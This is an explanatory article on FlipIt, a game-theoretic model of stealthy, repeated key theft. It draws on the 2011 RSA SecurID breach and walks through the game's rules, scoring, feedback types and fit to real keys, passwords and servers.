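# FlipIt: the game of stealthy takeover as a model of key theft

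## Keys that are stolen without anyone noticing

FlipIt is a two-player game that computer security researchers use to study theft. An attacker and a defender compete for control of one resource, such as a secret key or a computer. Either can seize it at any moment for a fixed cost, and neither sees the other do so. Marten van Dijk, Ari Juels and Alina Oprea of RSA Laboratories, the research arm of the security firm RSA, devised the game with Ronald Rivest, an MIT cryptographer and co-inventor of the RSA algorithm. They wanted to model a situation that most cryptography assumes won't happen, in which a thief takes the whole key without the owner noticing, and does so again some time after the owner has replaced it.

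### What a key does

A cryptographic key is a string of bits that an algorithm takes in along with the data. According to *Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025), a draft guideline from the US standards institute NIST, only someone who knows the key can reproduce, reverse or verify what the algorithm did. The holder of an encryption key can scramble a message and unscramble it. The holder of a private signature key can attach a mark to a document that anyone can check but nobody else can make. Barker and Barker compare a key to the combination of a safe, because even the strongest safe is no use against a burglar who knows the combination.

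That comparison also explains why cryptographic proofs assume that keys stay secret. Designers normally publish their algorithms, so the key is the only thing the rightful user has that the adversary lacks. A typical security proof shows that anyone who broke the scheme without the key could also solve some mathematical problem that nobody knows how to solve quickly. The proof can't guarantee that the key stays secret, and it no longer applies once an adversary has the key, because he can then decrypt by the same steps as the owner.

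Cryptographers had already somewhat loosened the assumption that keys stay secret before 2011. Secret sharing splits a key into pieces and stores them in different places, so that a thief has to collect several. Leakage-resilient cryptography protects a scheme even while the adversary keeps learning fragments of its secrets. With few exceptions, though, the adversary in this research never gets everything at once. Rivest (2011), in *Illegitimi non carborundum*, the slides of the talk that introduced FlipIt, remarked that such work only moves the line in the sand a bit. He compared most cryptography to the Maginot line, the French border fortifications that the German army went around in 1940. The defenders make good keys, distribute them properly, and then wait for an attack that they assume will stop short of stealing the keys.

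Barker and Barker use the term key compromise for when a key's protections fail and nobody can trust it to provide the security it should. Of the several kinds of compromise, which include substituting one key for another, FlipIt concerns disclosure, where an unauthorised person learns the key. A thief with an encryption key can read what the owner has already encrypted with it and whatever the owner encrypts with it later. A thief with a signature key can sign false documents, which makes genuine ones suspect too.

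The owner of a stolen key may not notice the theft, because a thief who copies the key leaves the original in place and working as before. The owner's messages still decrypt and the owner's signatures still verify. If the thief only reads intercepted traffic, nothing on the owner's side ever looks different. Forging signatures is riskier for the thief, since someone may find a document that the owner never signed. The break-in may leave traces, such as an odd log entry, but copying leaves no mark on the key. Barker and Barker call an undetected compromise the worst kind.

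### Replacing keys blind

An owner who learns that a cryptographic key has been compromised can stop using it, revoke it and issue a new one. The owner can also do this as a precaution, without any sign of a compromise. Replacing a key so that stolen copies of the old one stop working is called key rotation, and organisations usually do it on a schedule. Barker and Barker call the authorised life of a key its cryptoperiod, and suggest one to three years for a private signature key and less than two years for a key that encrypts data in transit.

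Rotating keys limits the damage from a theft but does not undo it. Suppose a company starts encrypting its mail with a new key every January, and a thief copies the key in March. He can read the company's mail until the end of December, as well as any mail he recorded from January to March. His copy won't decrypt messages sent under the next key, but he can still read the old ones, and rotation does not prevent him from stealing the new key in February.

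A company could shorten the thief's access by changing the key every week, but Barker and Barker describe the expense of changing keys as "painfully high" in some cases, such as when an organisation must decrypt and re-encrypt a very large database or replace keys held by many people in scattered places. Where people distribute keys by hand, frequent changes can also raise the risk of exposing one. The guideline therefore favours short cryptoperiods in general, with these exceptions, and lists the factors to consider. It suggests periods for each type of key but gives no formula for weighing the cost of a change against the harm from a theft that may not have happened.

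### The RSA breach of 2011

In 2011 attackers stole secrets from RSA, the firm that employed three of FlipIt's four authors. RSA sold SecurID tokens, small devices that display a short code which keeps changing. An employee logging in from outside the office types the current code along with a password. The token computes the code from the time and a secret number stored inside it, called the seed. The employer's server holds the same seed and uses it to check the code. The seed is effectively a key, because anyone who has it can compute the codes without the token. SiliconANGLE (2011) put the number of tokens in use at about 40 million, in 30,000 organisations.

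On 17 March 2011 RSA told its customers in an open letter that attackers had extracted information from its systems, some of it about SecurID. Uri Rivner of EMC, RSA's parent company, said the attackers got in by emailing low-profile employees, one of whom opened the attached spreadsheet (summarised in Wanner 2011, *RSA/EMC*). RSA wrote in its letter that it was confident the stolen information would not allow a successful direct attack on any SecurID customer, but conceded that it might help in a broader attack.

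Within months, somebody used the stolen information in a broader attack, an attempt against the American defence contractor Lockheed Martin. RSA confirmed this in a letter quoted in ITPro's *RSA offers token replacement after Lockheed attacks* (2011), and offered new tokens to some of its customers. Lockheed began replacing 45,000 tokens by mail, according to Dark Reading's *RSA Offers SecurID Token Replacement For Customers In Wake Of Lockheed Hack*. This was a form of key rotation. RSA had still not disclosed exactly what the attackers took. Outsiders suspected the seeds, and the replacement of tokens is consistent with that but doesn't prove it.

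The RSA breach is an imperfect example of unnoticed theft because RSA's systems detected the attack in progress. In *Written Testimony* to a committee of the US House of Representatives, RSA's executive chairman, Arthur Coviello (2011), presented this as the exception. He cited a Verizon report in which victims learned of 86 percent of the breaches studied from a third party, such as the police or a customer. That figure leaves out breaches that nobody found. Coviello also knew of only one attack on another organisation that had involved the stolen information, and that organisation reported that the attack had failed. The position of RSA's customers is closer to FlipIt than RSA's own, because if the thieves did take seeds, they had copied secrets that protected the customers' logins while the customers' tokens kept working normally.

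RSA's letter classed the attack as an advanced persistent threat (APT). The term refers to a well-funded attacker who stays hidden in a chosen target's systems for a long time, though people in the industry also use it for the attack itself. The definitions in NIST's glossary entry *advanced persistent threat* stress expertise, resources, repeated attempts over an extended period and adaptation to the defender's actions, but they do not require concealment. Van Dijk, Juels and colleagues' full paper, *FlipIt* (2013), does treat concealment as characteristic of APTs, describing attackers who advance slowly and keep a small footprint to avoid detection. Its examples include the Stuxnet worm, which disabled a uranium enrichment facility in Iran, and the attack on RSA, whose ultimate aim was reportedly to steal military secrets or intellectual property from organisations that relied on the tokens.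 It also mentions Aurora, a campaign whose targets included Adobe, Yahoo and the arms maker Northrop Grumman, according to SiliconANGLE.

### From the breach to a game

Van Dijk and colleagues cite these recent attacks as their motive and conclude that designers should assume repeated total compromise. "Total" means that the attacker learns the entire state of the system, including every key, so no secrets remain to build on. "Repeated" means that the attacker will find another way in after the defender throws him out. Van Dijk and colleagues quote the head of the National Security Agency's Information Assurance Directorate, who said that the agency works on the assumption that parts of its own systems are already compromised. Coviello similarly told the committee that organisations should consider compromise probable, if not inevitable.

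FlipIt assumes that every defence eventually fails. It is therefore useful for working out how much of the time an attacker will hold the key and what it costs the defender to reduce that share, but not for designing a better defence.

Rivest presented the game on 15 August 2011, five months after RSA's letter, at CRYPTO, a major annual cryptography conference. His talk was the International Association for Cryptologic Research's Distinguished Lecture for that year, according to Bristol Cryptography Blog's *FlipIt* (2012). The talk's title is mock Latin for "Don't let the bastards grind you down". Rivest used a riddle he credited to Abraham Lincoln: if you call a dog's tail a leg, how many legs does the dog have? The answer is four, because it doesn't matter what you call the tail. Rivest's corollary was that calling a string of bits a "secret key" doesn't make it secret and only identifies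 it as an interesting target. The *Journal of Cryptology* received the full paper in February 2012, put it online that October and printed it in 2013.

### Players, strategies and equilibrium

Game theory is the study of decisions whose results depend on what someone else decides. The people or organisations deciding are called players. Suppose the players are a bakery and a coffee kiosk on the same street. Each must decide by Saturday evening whether to open on Sunday, without knowing what the other has decided. The table gives their profits for the day in dollars, with the bakery's first.

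| | Kiosk opens | Kiosk stays shut |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery opens | 40, −10 | 80, 0 |
| Bakery stays shut | 0, 30 | 0, 0 |

A strategy is a complete plan for playing the game. Here it is "open", "stay shut", or a random choice between the two, which the kiosk's owner can make by tossing a coin. In a longer game, a strategy has to cover every situation where the player might have to act. A best response is the strategy that earns a player the most against a given strategy of the opponent's. If the bakery opens, the kiosk's best response is to stay shut and earn nothing, since opening would lose it $10. If the bakery stays shut, the kiosk should open and earn $30.

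If the bakery opens, it earns $40 when the kiosk also opens and $80 when the kiosk does not. If it stays closed, it earns nothing. Opening is therefore a strongly dominant strategy for the bakery, meaning that it does better than every alternative whatever the opponent does, so the bakery doesn't need to guess what the kiosk will do. Whether a strategy is dominant depends on which alternatives are available. If the bakery could also open for the morning only, opening all day might no longer be the best choice in every case, so a theorem about dominance has to specify the class of strategies it covers.

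The kiosk has no dominant strategy, but an owner who knows the figures in the table can work out that the bakery will open, and will therefore keep the kiosk shut. The result is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. The bakery would give up $80 by closing, and the kiosk would lose $10 by opening. An equilibrium need not be fair, and here the kiosk gets zero, which is the best it can do while the bakery is open. Players who don't know each other's figures may not find the equilibrium, and a burglar's figures are hard to know.

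Unlike the two shops, which decide once and can see each other's choice on Sunday morning, the owner of a key has to decide repeatedly when to replace it. A strategy is a timetable for replacing the key, or a rule that produces one. Each replacement costs the same whether or not the key had been stolen, but an owner who waits in order to save money may leave a thief in possession of it. FlipIt turns this problem into a game with a score, in which players must choose when to act without seeing whether they have already lost control of the key.

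## The rules, and a short game scored by hand

A game of FlipIt starts with the defender in control of the resource and never ends. Only one player can control the resource at a time, and each tries to hold it for as much of the time as possible while spending as little as possible on taking it.

### A button and a light

Van Dijk and colleagues explain the game by imagining that each player has a panel with one button and one light, and can't see the other player's panel. The only action is pressing the button, which is called a flip and leaves whoever pressed it in control. If the opponent had control until then, the flip is a takeover and the light flashes. If the player already had control, the light stays dark and the flip is wasted, though it costs just as much. In his slides, Rivest used "flip" only for takeovers and called wasted presses "flops". He added that players who are uncertain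 about the state of the game can't avoid flops.

Control belongs to the player who flipped most recently, so ten flips in a row by the same player amount to at most one takeover. Some descriptions suggest instead that every flip changes the owner. Jiao, Chen and Hong (2025), for example, write in *BG-FlipIn* that ownership alternates with each move, but their formulas follow the original rule. They also state that the resource is indivisible, so no player can hold part of a key.

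Time is continuous, so a player can flip at any moment. Van Dijk and colleagues add two rules to keep the game well defined. The first is that no player may flip infinitely many times in a finite period. A player who flipped at 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 of a second and so on would make infinitely many flips before the first second was up. None of those flips would be the last, so at the one-second mark nobody would count as the player who flipped most recently.

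Under the other rule, simultaneous flips cancel, so both players pay and control doesn't change. Ties hardly matter in continuous time, because they happen with probability zero under typical strategies, but they can be common in versions where time advances in whole steps. Greige and Chin (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning in FlipIt*, resolve ties in the defender's favour. Van Dijk and colleagues preferred cancelling because it treats the players alike. In their version, the players differ only in what a flip costs them, what they know, and who starts. The defender opens the game with a flip at time 0, which she also pays for.

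### Ten seconds of play

Suppose a player earns one point for each second in control and loses one point for each flip. The defender flips at 0, 4 and 9 seconds, and the attacker flips at 3, 6 and 7. The table shows both scores right after each flip, including the point lost for that flip.

| Time | Who flips | Result | Defender's score | Attacker's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Defender | Defender starts in control | −1 | 0 |
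| 3 | Attacker | Takeover | 2 | −1 |
| 4 | Defender | Takeover | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | Attacker | Takeover | 3 | −1 |
| 7 | Attacker | Wasted | 3 | −1 |
| 9 | Defender | Takeover | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | Nobody | Scoring stops | 3 | 1 |

The defender was in control from 0 to 3, from 4 to 6 and from 9 to 10, a total of six seconds. The attacker was in control for the other four. Each flipped three times and lost one point per flip, so the defender finishes with 3 points and the attacker with 1.

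The attacker's flip at 7 gained him no control, and without it he would have finished with 2 points. He couldn't have been sure of that beforehand, because the defender might have flipped just after 6. Still, van Dijk and colleagues point out that when a flip takes one point off the score, equal to one second of control, and gives no feedback, flipping twice within a second is never worthwhile. Skipping the earlier flip saves a point and loses at most the time between the two, which is less than a second. The attacker's flips at 6 and 7 are exactly one second apart, right at the rule's limit.

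The defender's last flip lost her one point and gained her only one back, because the scoring stopped at 10. In the real game she would have kept control until the attacker's next flip.

### Scoring a game that never ends

In an endless game the totals can grow without limit, so van Dijk and colleagues score players by their average per unit of time. A player's flip rate, written α, is the average number of flips per unit of time. The flip cost is k, measured in units of time in control. The player's benefit, β, is then

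β = share of time in control − k × α

By convention, the subscript 0 marks the defender's quantities and 1 marks the attacker's. In the ten seconds above, both players flipped at a rate of 0.3 per second. The defender averaged 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 points per second and the attacker averaged 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1. If they repeated the same ten seconds forever, these averages would be their benefits.

Most patterns of play lead to averages that settle down in this way, but some don't. Suppose the defender holds the resource from second 1 to second 2, the attacker from 2 to 4, the defender from 4 to 8, and so on, with each stretch twice as long as the one before. The defender's share of the time keeps swinging, approaching two thirds at the end of each of her stretches and one third at the end of each of his. To get a single number in such cases, van Dijk and colleagues define benefit as the lower limit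 ("lim inf") of the running average, which is the lowest level that it keeps returning to or approaching. Here that is one third for each player, since the flips become so rare that their average cost approaches zero. If the players flip at random times, the benefit is the expected value over the possible outcomes.

Because benefit is a long-run average, one-time events don't affect it, including the cost of the defender's opening flip and any head start she gets before the attacker first moves. The largest possible benefit is 1, which the defender would get if nobody flipped again after time 0. Either player can guarantee a benefit of at least zero by never flipping, apart from the defender's opening flip. The benefit of a player who flips too much has no lower limit.

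Economists often score endless games by discounting instead, so that a point counts for less the later it comes. Van Dijk and colleagues considered discounting but left it out because the plain average is simpler to work with when at least one player ignores what the other does. The average suits an organisation that expects to defend its keys indefinitely, but it would be much less suitable for a thief who needs one particular document by a set date.

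### Why the game is not zero-sum

In a zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses. Control of the resource does work like that, because every second that belongs to the defender is a second that the attacker goes without. The points that players spend on flips, however, go to nobody. In the worked game the two players earned ten points between them from ten seconds of control and spent six on flips, which left four to share, and indeed 3 + 1 = 4. At any moment the two running averages satisfy

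β0 + β1 = 1 − k0α0 − k1α1

and the same holds for the long-run benefits as long as the averages settle. (In the example with the doubling stretches they don't, and the two benefits add up to only two thirds, although the players spend next to nothing.)

FlipIt is not zero-sum, as the attacker's wasted flip at 7 shows. Without it, he would have gained a point and the defender would have lost nothing, which can't happen in a zero-sum game. *QFlip* (Oakley and Oprea, 2019) and *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* (2015) both correctly describe FlipIt as non-zero-sum. *FlipDyn in Graphs* (Banik, Bopardikar and Hovakimyan, 2024) calls it zero-sum in its review of earlier work. That paper's own takeover game is zero-sum because, unlike FlipIt, it credits the defender with whatever the attacker spends.

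Both players can therefore be better off if both flip less. Rivest illustrated this with a table in which each player may flip slowly, every ten seconds, or fast, every five. They flip at equal intervals after a random start, and each flip costs 1. The table below lists the defender's benefit first.

| | Attacker slow | Attacker fast |
|---|---|---|
| Defender slow | 0.40, 0.40 | 0.15, 0.55 |
| Defender fast | 0.55, 0.15 | 0.30, 0.30 |

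When the players flip at the same rate, each has control half of the time on average, so two slow players get 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 each and two fast players get 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 each. When one is slow and the other fast, the slow player keeps control after each flip until the fast player's next one, which comes 2.5 seconds later on average. The slow player therefore has control for a quarter of each ten-second interval, and deducting 0.1 for its flips leaves 0.15. Rivest's slide lists this benefit as −0.10, which must be a slip, since the two players' benefits have to add up to 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7.

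With the corrected figures, the table is still a Prisoner's Dilemma, as Rivest intended, a game in which two players who each follow their own interest reach a result that is worse for both. Each player does better by flipping fast whatever the other does, but if both flip fast, each gets 0.30 instead of 0.40.

### What a player learns from a flip

So far the players have learned only from the light. Van Dijk and colleagues define several types of "feedback", their term for what a player learns about the opponent's past flips by flipping. The differences are easiest to see at second 9 of the worked game, when the defender flips for the first time since second 4. In the table, she gets the same type of feedback throughout.

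| Type of feedback | What the defender learns at 9 | What she can conclude about losing control |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | She may not have lost it at all |
| Previous mover (the light) | The attacker was in control | She lost it some time between 4 and 9 |
| Last move | The attacker last flipped at 7 | She lost it after 4 and no later than 7 |
| Score | She has 2 points and he has 1 | She lost it at 6 |
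| Full history | He flipped at 3, 6 and 7 | She lost it at 6 |

Last-move feedback gives the exact time of the attacker's most recent flip, which is not necessarily when he took control. Here the defender learns "7", although she lost control at 6. She will never learn of the flip at 6, because her next flip will again reveal only his latest one. As Oakley and Oprea note, a player with this kind of feedback can't work out when she lost control if the opponent has flipped more than once since her last flip. Greige and Chin give a similar case, in which one player flips at steps 1 and 6 and the other at 0, 2 and 4, and the first player never learns of the flip at 2.

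Scores are more useful for this purpose. The defender's score of 2 after three flips means that she has held the resource for five seconds. When she flipped at 4, her score was 1 after two flips, so she had held it for three seconds. She has held it for two more seconds since then, so she must have lost control at 6. She can't detect the flip at 7 directly from the scores, but if she knows the attacker's flip cost, she can tell that he has flipped three times.

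Accounts of the game differ on which type of feedback is the default. In his 2011 talk, Rivest said that in "basic" FlipIt every flip reveals all previous moves, and a blog report of the talk, *Crypto '11 (belated)* (2011), describes it the same way. In the informal part of van Dijk and colleagues' paper, the light on the panel shows only who had control before the flip. In their formal definition, players get no useful feedback by default. Many summaries say that players discover the state of the game when they flip, which is true of the version with the light but not of the formal default. The difference matters when applying the paper's theorems, because a result about opponents who learn nothing may not hold against one who acts on what the light shows.

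Van Dijk and colleagues define a player's view as the list of the player's own flips so far, with the feedback from each. With last-move feedback, the defender's view after second 9 records that she flipped at 0, flipped at 4 and learned that the attacker had last flipped at 3, and flipped at 9 and learned that the attacker had last flipped at 7. A strategy is a rule, possibly involving chance, that turns any view into a waiting time until the next flip. "Wait five seconds after a wasted flip but only three after a takeover" is a strategy that needs feedback showing at least which of the two each flip was. A player is non-adaptive if the flip times don't depend on anything learned during play. Such a player could draw up the whole endless timetable before the start, including the results of any coin tosses, and would follow it against every opponent.

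### What a player knows before the start

A player may also learn something about the opponent before the first flip. Van Dijk and colleagues consider a player who learns the opponent's long-run flip rate, and one who learns the opponent's strategy but not the outcome of any chance events in it. Suppose the attacker rolls a die after each flip and waits that many seconds before flipping again. A defender who knows his rate knows that he flips about 0.29 times per second, or once every 3.5 seconds on average. If she knows his strategy, she knows that he rolls a die, but not what he will roll.

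A non-adaptive player can use advance knowledge of the opponent's rate or strategy to schedule its flips. Van Dijk and colleagues argue that this knowledge makes no difference to a player with last-move or full-history feedback, who can work out both during the game. That takes time, but in an endless game any finite period of learning does not affect the long-run average. The argument fails for short games. In *A Behavioral Investigation of the FlipIt Game*, Nochenson and Grossklags had people play 20-second rounds and told some of them in advance about an opponent who flipped at equal intervals. The best-informed group was told the interval and the time of the first flip, and could calculate every later one.

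Revealing such information can help a player. Suppose each player flips at regular intervals after a random start, and each flip costs 1. Van Dijk and colleagues found that when the players choose their rates without knowing each other's, both have a benefit of zero in equilibrium. If the attacker learns the defender's rate before choosing his own, she can get almost 0.5 by committing to flip so often that he sees no profit in playing and drops out. This works only if he believes her and then acts in his own interest.

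### Hidden flips and unknown costs

A game has imperfect information when players don't see all the moves the others have made, and incomplete information when they don't know some part of the set-up, such as an opponent's costs or available strategies. FlipIt always has imperfect information, because even a defender with full-history feedback learns the history only when he flips, and the attacker may move again a moment later.

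When van Dijk and colleagues discuss how players should choose their flip rates, they assume that both know the flip costs, though they mention that one can also study the game with incomplete information, where payoffs or sets of strategies are unknown. Not knowing an opponent's costs is a separate problem from not seeing his moves. In the worked game, if each flip had cost the attacker 3 points instead of 1, the same ten seconds would have left him with 4 − 9 = −5. A defender who saw every flip still couldn't tell whether he was making a profit unless she knew his cost.

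Greige and Chin say players have incomplete information because they discover the current state only by flipping, though the usual term for this is imperfect information. Jiao and colleagues give an example of incomplete information, a Bayesian game in which the defender's organisation has an insider who may be malicious, careless or in the attacker's pay. The defender knows only how likely each possibility is, and she picks the flip rate that serves her best on average.

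Merely not knowing which strategy the opponent has picked is neither of these. On Saturday evening, the owner of the coffee kiosk knew every figure in the table but not which strategy the opponent had picked.

### Turns, stages and duels

FlipIt has no turns, unlike chess or backgammon, where each player sees the other's move before replying. In the worked game, the attacker moved twice in a row, at times 6 and 7, and the defender couldn't respond in between because she didn't know the attacker had moved.

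FlipIt is also not a repeated game in the strict sense, although Oakley and Oprea loosely call it one. In a repeated game the players play the same small game again and again, as the bakery and the kiosk would if they faced the same decision every weekend. Van Dijk and colleagues point out that a repeated game proceeds in stages and every player moves in every stage, whereas in FlipIt time is normally continuous and players don't know when the opponent moves. They also note that each stage of a repeated game starts afresh. Opening one Sunday doesn't give the kiosk control of the street the next Sunday, but an attacker who controls the resource at midnight still controls it a second later. FlipIt most resembles a repeated game when both players get feedback and react to each other, because they can then reward restraint or punish aggression, much as in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

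The lack of a known end also matters. If both players know that a game will stop at second 10, and the flip cost is 1, neither gains by flipping in the last second. Greige and Chin suggest that players reasoning backwards from the end would conclude that they should never flip, but that can't be right in general. If the defender held the resource and never flipped again, the attacker could flip once near the start and finish with almost nine points. To avoid such effects, Greige and Chin also provide for games that stop at a random time, so that players can't plan for the last second.

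FlipIt is related to the older games of timing, in which players decide when to act rather than what to do. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American military think tank, worked on these games from 1948, and mathematicians in Eastern Europe later published many papers on them, according to Nochenson and Grossklags. The most studied class, described in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Game involving the choice of the moment of time*, consists of zero-sum games in which two players each choose a single moment to act.

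Duels are the best-known example. Two opponents with loaded guns walk towards each other, and each wants to fire first but also to be close enough to shoot accurately. The weapons have a limited number of rounds, and a duel can be noisy or silent (*Duel*, Encyclopedia of Mathematics). In a noisy duel, the shooters can hear each other's attempts (blog post *silent duels and an old paper of restrepo*, 2018).

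A silent duel is close to FlipIt, since neither player knows whether the other has already fired and missed. Van Dijk and colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, the stealth in their game was new to game theory. Silent duels had it decades earlier if stealth only means that players can't observe each other's actions. But a duellist who has been hit knows it, and the duel is over. In FlipIt, even a successful attack is silent, and play continues without the loser knowing they have lost control. FlipIt also doesn't limit the number of flips, though each one lowers the player's score, and every flip works, however early it comes.

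Van Dijk and colleagues claim a further advantage over earlier models of computer security, most of which had the players move at the same time and see the full state of the game. They cite a complaint by Hamilton and colleagues that moves in such models happen instantly, whereas real operations take varying amounts of time, and say that FlipIt addresses this by letting players move whenever they like. That only partly addresses the complaint, because the flip itself still takes no time.

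## Why the rules suit stolen keys and long intrusions

The game treats a flip as instantaneous, which is a fair simplification for a stolen key. A break-in may take weeks, but copying the key takes a moment, and the thief can use the copy immediately. Most of the game's other rules also closely match facts about keys. The scoring is harder to defend, because time in control is not always a good measure of what a thief has gained.

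### What each rule stands for

The attacker flips by copying the key, and the defender flips by replacing it. The defender starts in control because she generated the key and nobody has had a chance to copy it. Once the attacker has a copy, he is in control for as long as it works, even if the defender still uses the key every day.

The attacker's flip cost represents what it takes to break in. He may have to write an email that tricks an employee into opening an infected attachment, or find a flaw in the company's software. Every flip in the game works, while many real attempts fail, but the failures can be counted as part of the cost of the attempt that succeeds. The defender's flip cost is labour and disruption. She can also raise the attacker's cost. Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues suggest in *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy* that she split a key among several servers so that a thief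 learns nothing until he has broken into all of them, which multiplies his cost by the number of servers. This assumes that each server takes a separate attack, so the split adds little if one administrator's password opens them all.

The game has no turns because thieves don't announce their attacks or wait for the owner to respond. It has no end because a determined attacker comes back. Players can't see who is in control because a copied key still works for its owner. *FlipLeakage* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2016) cites a 2015 presentation in which Microsoft's chief executive put the average time to detect a successful attack at over 200 days. According to van Dijk and colleagues, a defender who discovers an intruder may also keep the discovery secret, so that the intruder doesn't change methods and escape detection again.

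### Four things to steal

Van Dijk and colleagues apply the game to several resources besides keys. The flips are easy to identify in each case, but what each player can notice varies by resource.

| Resource | Attacker's flip | Defender's flip | How the thief notices a change | How the owner may notice the theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decryption key | Copies the key | Replaces the key | New messages no longer decrypt | Hardly at all, if he only reads |
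| Signing key | Copies the key | Replaces the key | He sees a signature made with the new key | Someone finds a forged message |
| Password | Cracks or buys it | Resets it | His login fails | The account shows a login that wasn't hers |
| Computer | Uses a software flaw or a stolen login | Reinstalls or patches the software | He loses access | Monitoring turns up something odd |

The thief with a decryption key has the best position, because he can eavesdrop without touching the owner's systems and can test his copy on each new message he intercepts. Van Dijk and colleagues call such a test a probe, an action that lets a player check who has control without changing it. The basic game has no probes, so an attacker there has to flip, which lowers his score, to find out who has control. The owner of the key has no probe in either case. She learns nothing when she replaces the key, so she has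 to play non-adaptively.

A thief can check whether a stolen password still works by logging in, but Bowers and colleagues point out that if the system logs failed attempts, each one may trigger an investigation. They model him as a last-move attacker, who learns at each of his flips exactly when the defender last flipped. This is a loose match, because a thief who finds that his password no longer works knows that the owner has reset it, but not when. If he can safely try it every hour, though, he learns of a reset within the hour and doesn't have to flip first. He only has to notice the reset, whereas a last-move attacker who wants to flip just after the defender has to predict her next flip. FlipIt hides each player's flips from the other, which for passwords and decryption keys fits the defender much better than the attacker.

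A stolen signing key is riskier to use because a forgery may expose the thief. Van Dijk and colleagues suggest modelling this with a game that reveals who is in control only with some probability, since the owner has to find a forgery and recognise it as one. Likewise, the thief learns that the owner has changed the key only when he sees something she has signed with the new one. They also suggest modelling the theft of a key separately from its use. In the basic game an attacker gains just by being in control, but a thief gains from a signing key only by forging signatures, and each forgery puts his access at risk.

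*A survey of key evolving cryptosystems* (Franklin, 2006) describes "tamper evident" signatures, which make forgery easier to detect. The owner's key changes each period using fresh random numbers. A thief who updates his stolen copy will draw different numbers, so his key stops matching the owner's. Anyone can run a public test on two signatures to check whether they came from the same sequence of keys. If they didn't, somebody has stolen the key, although the test doesn't show which signature is the forgery. Detection also requires the owner to keep signing.

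With a computer, the main difference is the defender's cost. To clean a physical machine thoroughly, she has to wipe it and reinstall all its software. Bowers and colleagues say that she can restore a virtual machine, a simulated computer running on a real one, from a clean stored copy in a couple of minutes. Restoring still has a cost, because a data centre can't restart all its machines at once without interrupting its service.

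### One large game or many small ones

An APT involves many resources, and van Dijk and colleagues offer two ways to fit it into the game. One treats everything the defender wants to protect, including computers, networks and document stores, as a single resource. The attacker flips it by running a whole campaign that gives him control of the systems that matter. The defender flips it by cleaning up the entire organisation, which means patching every machine, resetting every password and reinstalling the critical servers.

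This large game is simple, and the all-or-nothing rule makes some sense here because an intruder can use one machine the defender missed to get back into the others. But van Dijk and colleagues limit it to attackers who want lasting control, not those with a single mission. The people who took the SecurID data from RSA arguably had a single mission, since they could leave RSA's network once they had the data. The large game also can't represent an attacker with only partial control.

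The other approach treats the APT as a chain of small games, one for each stage of the break-in. The attacker might first play for an employee's password, then for a server and finally for a key stored on the server. His overall success depends on which of these games he is winning. Suppose that he controls the password and the server half of the time each, and that the two games are independent. If he needs both to read certain documents, he can read them a quarter of the time. If either is enough, he can read them three quarters of the time. An analyst therefore has to know how the organisation's systems depend on one another to interpret the results of the small games. Laszka and colleagues' *FlipThem* (2014) extends FlipIt to several resources in this way.

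However, real break-ins are rarely independent. An attacker who has the password can usually take over the server more easily. In the chain of small games, the flip cost in one game should therefore depend on who controls the resource in another, but basic FlipIt keeps it fixed.

### Where the clock misleads

In FlipIt, a player gains at a constant rate while in control. This rule fits a thief who reads messages as they arrive, because his gain stops when the owner changes the key. It fits less well when he uses the key to read messages he recorded before he had it.

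FlipIt undervalues frequent rotation of decryption keys, because a stolen key can also decrypt messages sent before the theft. In the earlier example, the company changes its encryption key every January. If a thief records its mail all year but copies the key only at the start of December, he is in control for one month out of twelve in FlipIt, but he can read all twelve months of mail. If the company had changed its key every month and destroyed the old ones, he could read only December's mail. In FlipIt, the eleven changes from February to December would be wasted because the company was already in control each time, but they would have protected the mail from the other eleven months.

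Some attackers record messages with no immediate prospect of getting the key. MacRumors' *Apple Announces 'Groundbreaking' New Security Protocol for iMessage* (2024) describes "Harvest Now, Decrypt Later", in which well-resourced attackers use cheap storage to collect encrypted data, hoping to decrypt it once they have a powerful enough quantum computer. In FlipIt's terms, these attackers are building up a reward before their first flip.

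Stored documents cause the opposite problem. A thief who copies a whole archive on his first day gains little by staying for a second. If the defender throws him out after one day in thirty, her share of control is 97 percent, but he still has the archive. Bowers and colleagues avoid this problem in their key-rotation example by assuming that employees continually create, update and remove documents, so that access is worth about the same every day. That assumption is reasonable for a busy shared drive, but not for the blueprints of a finished product.

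The third difficulty is that the defender's flip may not shut the attacker out. If the attacker got the key by taking over the server that stores it, and the defender replaces the key without cleaning the server, the attacker can copy the new key as soon as it arrives. The defender has used a flip and gained almost nothing, while the attacker has flipped again with almost no effort. Dodis, Katz and colleagues, in *Key-Insulated Public Key Cryptosystems*, expect an intruder who gets into a user's storage to stay for several key changes in a row, until the user detects him or restarts the machine. The large game handles this better because the defender's flip there includes cleaning the servers as well as changing the keys.

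### Keys that limit the damage

Cryptographers have addressed some of these problems by designing keys that change over time. In the public-key systems that Franklin surveys, each user has a public key, which others use to encrypt messages to her or check her signatures, and a matching secret key. Her secret key changes at the end of every period, such as a day, while the public key stays the same. This makes changing keys easier, because she doesn't have to send everyone a new public key.

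In a forward-secure scheme, the user's software computes the next secret key from the current one and then erases the current one. The computation can't feasibly be reversed, so a thief who copies Wednesday's key can't work out Tuesday's. Encrypted messages he recorded on Tuesday stay unreadable. If the key is used for signing, he can't forge a document that passes as Tuesday's.

Franklin explains an encryption scheme of this kind that Canetti, Halevi and Katz published in 2003. The scheme arranges the secret keys in a branching tree, with one key for each period. Anyone who has a key can compute the keys on the branches below it, but no others. The user starts with only the key at the root. At the end of the first period, she computes the two keys directly below the root and erases the root key. She continues down the tree in the same way, keeping only the keys she needs to compute those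 for the current and later periods. A tree with three levels below the root covers 15 periods.

But the thief can run the same computation, so if he copies Wednesday's key, he can work out Thursday's and every later one. An update in a forward-secure scheme is therefore not a flip in FlipIt's terms, because it doesn't take control away from a thief. The user still has to replace the whole key pair to get rid of him. Forward security solves the problem of recorded messages, which FlipIt leaves out, but it doesn't reduce the thief's time in control, which FlipIt counts.

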